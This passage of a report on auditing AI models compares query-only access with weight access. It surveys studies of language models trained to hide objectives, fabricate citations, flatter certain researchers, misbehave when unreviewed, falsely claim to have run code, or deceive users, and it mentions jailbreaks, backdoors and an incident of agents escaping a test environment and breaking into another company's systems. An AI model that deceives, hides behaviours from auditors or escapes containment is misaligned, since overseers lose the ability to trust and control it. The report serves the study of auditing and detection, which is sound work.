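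Its surrogates had a mean R-squared of 0.976. Giving it the weights made little difference. For the two clean neural networks, the mean was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

### Many other reported problems

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them against the models, and 60% of those failed the preset check, though they had expected 10% or less to fail. A reported jump, for example, passed only if the model's average prediction jumped by at least 0.25 in log-odds at that point.

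Most of the 655 failed reports described real behaviour. When Liu and Yang re-examined them, they found that 412 described effects too small to pass and 79 described behaviour that occurred only for some patients. The other 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described behaviour they could not find in the model. They chose these categories after seeing the results, so the 15% is less reliable than the 60% failure rate, but it is probably closer to the rate of outright errors.

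Audits of clean models listed 17.3 problems on average, compared with 10.0 for faulty models, so a long list is not a sign of a serious fault. The number of reported problems depended more on the type of model. Logistic regressions averaged 1.5 and gradient-boosted trees 19.0, because a tree model's output changes in small jumps.

The order of the list was more useful. The planted fault came first in 68 of the 69 successful audits. Of the 24 audits of clean models, 21 listed at least one problem, but the first problem listed passed the check in only 6. A tester who ran this check, which needs only queries, on just the first item in each list would have raised an alarm in at least 68 of the 72 audits of faulty models and in 6 of the 24 audits of clean ones.

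An accurate description of a model includes the noise it has learned, and the clean models had learned a lot. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra listed in them, only 11% held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs.

### A script that found every fault

Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program that looked for the same faults using only queries. To find subgroups, it searched combinations of up to three conditions, such as old age plus a particular symptom, and reported those whose log-odds differed by at least 0.5 from what the patients' other inputs implied. It also checked whether any of ten established risk factors lowered the predicted risk on average. To find jumps, it varied age, blood pressure and time since the stroke separately and reported the largest jump for each if it was at least 0.5. The program found all 24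 faults, and none of its 45 reports failed the check.

The comparison favours the script. Liu and Yang knew which kinds of fault to look for and gave the script the list of risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. The script also measured problems in the same way as the check, so its reports were almost certain to pass. Even so, an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial run, and Liu and Yang had to improve it before the experiment. A buyer can therefore rely on a cheap program to find faults that the buyer can describe in advance, but should first plant a few such faults to test the program.

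The experiment doesn't show how well either method finds an unexpected kind of fault, because the prompt named all three kinds. The faults were also large, and the subgroups were defined by only two or three conditions. With 30 yes-or-no conditions, there are 4,060 combinations of three and 142,506 combinations of five. At two queries per combination, the lender's 10,000 queries would cover all the combinations of three but only a small fraction of the combinations of five. GPT-6 Astra had no such limit on queries, because the tool limited each call's running time and output length but not the number of patients.

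### The same audits with and without the weights

In an earlier experiment comparing the two kinds of access, the same researchers trained small neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted an artificial relationship in most of the networks (Liu and Yang, 2026, *Computation, not weight access*). GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 runs where it could run calculations, 27 with the weights and 12 with queries alone. In the query-only runs, its estimates of the relationship's strength were within 10% of the true value.

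One fault arose through training, as a real one might. The simulated records left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as would happen if their families had taken them home to die. A network trained on these records underestimated the group's risk by 1.6 in log-odds. GPT-6 Astra identified the group in all six runs, three with access to the weights and three without.

Liu and Yang conclude that the ability to run calculations mattered more than access to the weights. Without a calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra read the weights of the smallest networks well but became unreliable when a network had 3,457 weights. Liu and Yang discuss a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which query access worked less well than reading the weights. That study allowed only a limited number of requests and no calculation tool, which probably explains the difference.

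The largest network in these experiments had 38,401 weights and 20 inputs. Language models have billions of weights and accept any text, so good results on small networks don't show that queries alone would be enough to test language models.

### The case against query-only audits

The best-known argument for deeper access comes from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. It has three main premises:

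1. Serious failures are often rare, and ordinary tests miss them.
2. No practical number of queries can cover all possible inputs.
3. A model's internals contain information about failures that its outputs don't provide.

They conclude that a rigorous audit needs more than queries.

There is good evidence that serious failures in language models can be rare. Casper and colleagues mention jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone has trained into a model. Standard test sets usually contain neither. But a back-test can reveal serious failures that are common, such as the sepsis cases that Epic's model missed at Michigan.

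The premise about coverage is correct because a tester can run only a finite number of tests, but access to the weights doesn't always solve the problem. If the lender's score were a small decision tree, a tester who could see the tree could list every jump in the score. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model this completely, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that scaling up this kind of analysis is an open challenge.

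Access to the internals helps more with some models than with others. A tester who has a neural network's weights can calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input, in one pass through the network. Estimating the gradient from queries takes one query for the starting point and another for each input. That is 5 queries for the lender's four numerical inputs, but about 150,000 for a small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Having the weights therefore makes little difference for the lender's score, but it makes searches for the worst input much more effective on image models.

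Testers without the weights can sometimes get this advantage by using open models. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers created several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on open models and then sending them to the closed ones. This works only if both models share the weakness.

A model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose a tester worries that a language model adapts its answers to the user's politics. Queries can only provide examples in which the model doesn't adapt. If the tester also has access to the activations, they can train a classifier on them to predict whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model probably has no information about the user's politics. But one classifier's failure is weak evidence, because a better one might succeed.

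The premises support the conclusion that deeper access lets an auditor find more, but they don't show that it is worthwhile for every model. Casper and colleagues accept that deeper access doesn't guarantee a rigorous audit, but they warn that a poor audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in the model. They therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had. The lender can follow this advice by stating in its validation report that the tester could only query the model.

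### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers have also planted faults in language models. In a 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model that had been trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in how training scored its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the team limited to an API failed, while a team with the weights and the training data succeeded.

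This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but just one team had only API access, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. The comparison also doesn't show how much the weights helped separately from the training data.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger game without human teams. They trained each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One behaviour was inventing citations about AI safety, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, with no penalty for wrong ones.

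With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box methods, and they raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used another language model to generate many varied prompts, which made the model under test continue raw text, write the user's next message, or continue an answer the tester had begun. Not every commercial API permits these formats, so a buyer may not be able to use all of them.

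Tools that read or altered the activations helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points, partly because the agent followed false leads. One tool, meant to make the models more honest, often led them to confess to misbehaviour they didn't have.

These results show how well one agent used the tools, and a more capable agent might make better use of internal information. On the hardest models, though, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. None of the tools provided training data, so the experiment didn't test whether training data would have helped, as it may have in the 2025 game.

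*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that deeper access can succeed where prompts fail. The researchers trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. In that case, one model left out warnings about obvious dangers. They also trained a well-behaved control for each model. They then tried ten prompting methods, collecting 100 answers per model with each, and the misbehaviour appeared at indistinguishable rates in the faulty models and the controls.

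Kane and colleagues then trained every model briefly on 450 open examples of the misbehaviour while allowing only a small share of the weights to change. When that share was 5%, each faulty model picked up the behaviour faster than its control. To compare different behaviours, they calculated

*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1)

where *e*(*p*) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share *p* of the adjustable weights, and *e*(1) is the same measure after training all of them. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour, but 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive prompt search hadn't found in the model.

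A tester using this method has to guess the behaviour but not what triggers it. A tester who guessed the trigger could have exposed the faulty models with ordinary prompts. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. They suggest that vendors could offer it through an API that lets customers train a model further, so a buyer might be able to use it without seeing the weights.

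### Black-box access as the necessary minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that an auditor can't do without black-box access to the finished model. Training data, training methods and model design all shape a model, but none of them determines it. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor who has never queried a model can't say how it behaves.

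Facebook's news feed is an example of what auditors can and can't learn from training details. Around 2017, one of its ranking formulas gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", and the feed promoted more emotional content as a result. An auditor who saw the formula early might have asked whether it would promote such content, but to measure the effect, they would have had to see which posts the system ranked highly.

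Cen and Alur list practical advantages of queries too: the vendor doesn't have to hand over its trade secrets, auditors can test situations that haven't arisen yet, and the same tests work on the next version of the model. Cen and Alur also write that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, which is true only if the vendor and the buyer deploy the system that the auditor tested.

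Whether an auditor needs more than queries depends on what the audit is meant to establish. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the requirement and the auditor's assumptions determine the evidence needed. For instance, New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit comparing how often an automated hiring tool selects candidates of different sexes and races. Because the law concerns outcomes, Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access and a realistic set of candidates. An auditor who wants to know why the developer built the tool that way, or whether they followed good practice, needs other evidence.

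Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that queries are useful but leave some questions unanswered. They differ more on how much access should be standard. Cen and Alur think full access is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor a procedure to the internals of every system. Casper and colleagues fear that if query-only audits become the norm, regulators will find it hard to demand more access later.

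### How much access, data and computing power are worth

Goyal and colleagues tested how the value of access depends on the question. For each of three tasks, they trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: how deeply the auditor could access the model, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditing network was.

The auditors' first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. In auditors of at least moderate size, more queries, up to 100, reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while more access to the model reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This is expected because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and each query adds evidence about those averages. Larger auditing networks also helped, but Goyal and colleagues trained them on 1,155 similar models whose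 gaps they knew. The lender has no such collection, so it would have to estimate the gap directly from more queries.

For the other two tasks, Goyal and colleagues report the AUROC, called the AUC in earlier sections. A lie detector's AUROC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In the second task, a dishonest vendor sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a similar input for which the model made the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no predictions did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50, no matter how many queries it had. Averaged over the other settings, access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by a further 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05.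 The average with full access was still only about 0.7.

The lender is in a better position than an auditor who sees only yes-or-no predictions, because it receives a score, which already helps somewhat in this experiment. Goyal and colleagues' auditors also had to judge each response separately, on models they had never seen, whereas the lender has sent thousands of queries to one model. If its surrogate fits well, a score taken from a different applicant would often leave a large residual. The surrogate wouldn't help if the vendor gave false responses from the start, because the lender would have fitted it to them.

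The third task was to detect lies by four open language models. Researchers had instructed the models to deceive the user about simple facts, and the auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instruction. The AUROC depended on both access and the number of labelled examples:

| What the auditor could see | 100 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
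| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer with 100 examples was therefore slightly better than 3,000 examples without that access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A vendor could provide most of the benefit by releasing the activations of a single layer.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose 1 reply in 100 is a lie, and the detector's scores for lies and for honest replies follow normal curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.98, a threshold that catches 90% of the lies also flags about 5% of the honest replies, so only about one flagged reply in seven is a lie.

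The detectors also did badly on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. In one new kind, the model denied knowing an answer when the user had stated a harmful intent. With full access and the most data, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on the new ones. By the same calculation, a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 would flag about three quarters of honest replies if it were set to catch 90% of lies. When the models lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, the detectors for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance.

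More training data usually made this problem slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned features specific to one kind of lie. Casper and colleagues' premise that internals carry extra information holds in this experiment, but testers need examples of the right kind of lie to use that information, so they can't count on activations to reveal a kind of deception they haven't anticipated.

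### Documents and training data

Casper and colleagues introduced the term "outside-the-box" access for documents, source code and training data, which answer different questions from the weights.

In the earlier example of a district whose applicants receive an extra 0.4 in log-odds, the lender could use the weights to confirm the effect, but not to tell whether it is justified. The training data would show whether the effect is based on thousands of loans or a dozen. The lender could also learn from documents which borrowers the vendor studied and how it defined default. That definition can matter as much as Epic's definition of sepsis did.

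Casper and colleagues add that a vendor's test records help an auditor choose tests the vendor hasn't run, and that knowing what shortcuts the developers took helps the auditor decide where to look for faults. For instance, if people from only one region labelled the training examples, a tester can concentrate on inputs from other regions. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets directly found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They didn't have to guess which prompts would make a model reproduce it.

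Documents can be wrong or out of date, so a tester should check them with queries where possible. Outside investigators can't always do so. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation into OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. They couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't test for themselves how it would behave in other situations. They also had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

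Vendors often refuse deeper access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards such as confidentiality agreements, visits to the vendor's premises, and APIs that run an auditor's analysis without releasing the weights. A small lender is unlikely to obtain all of this from a large vendor, but it could ask for a few items, starting with the definition of default, a description of the training population, and the results of the vendor's own tests.
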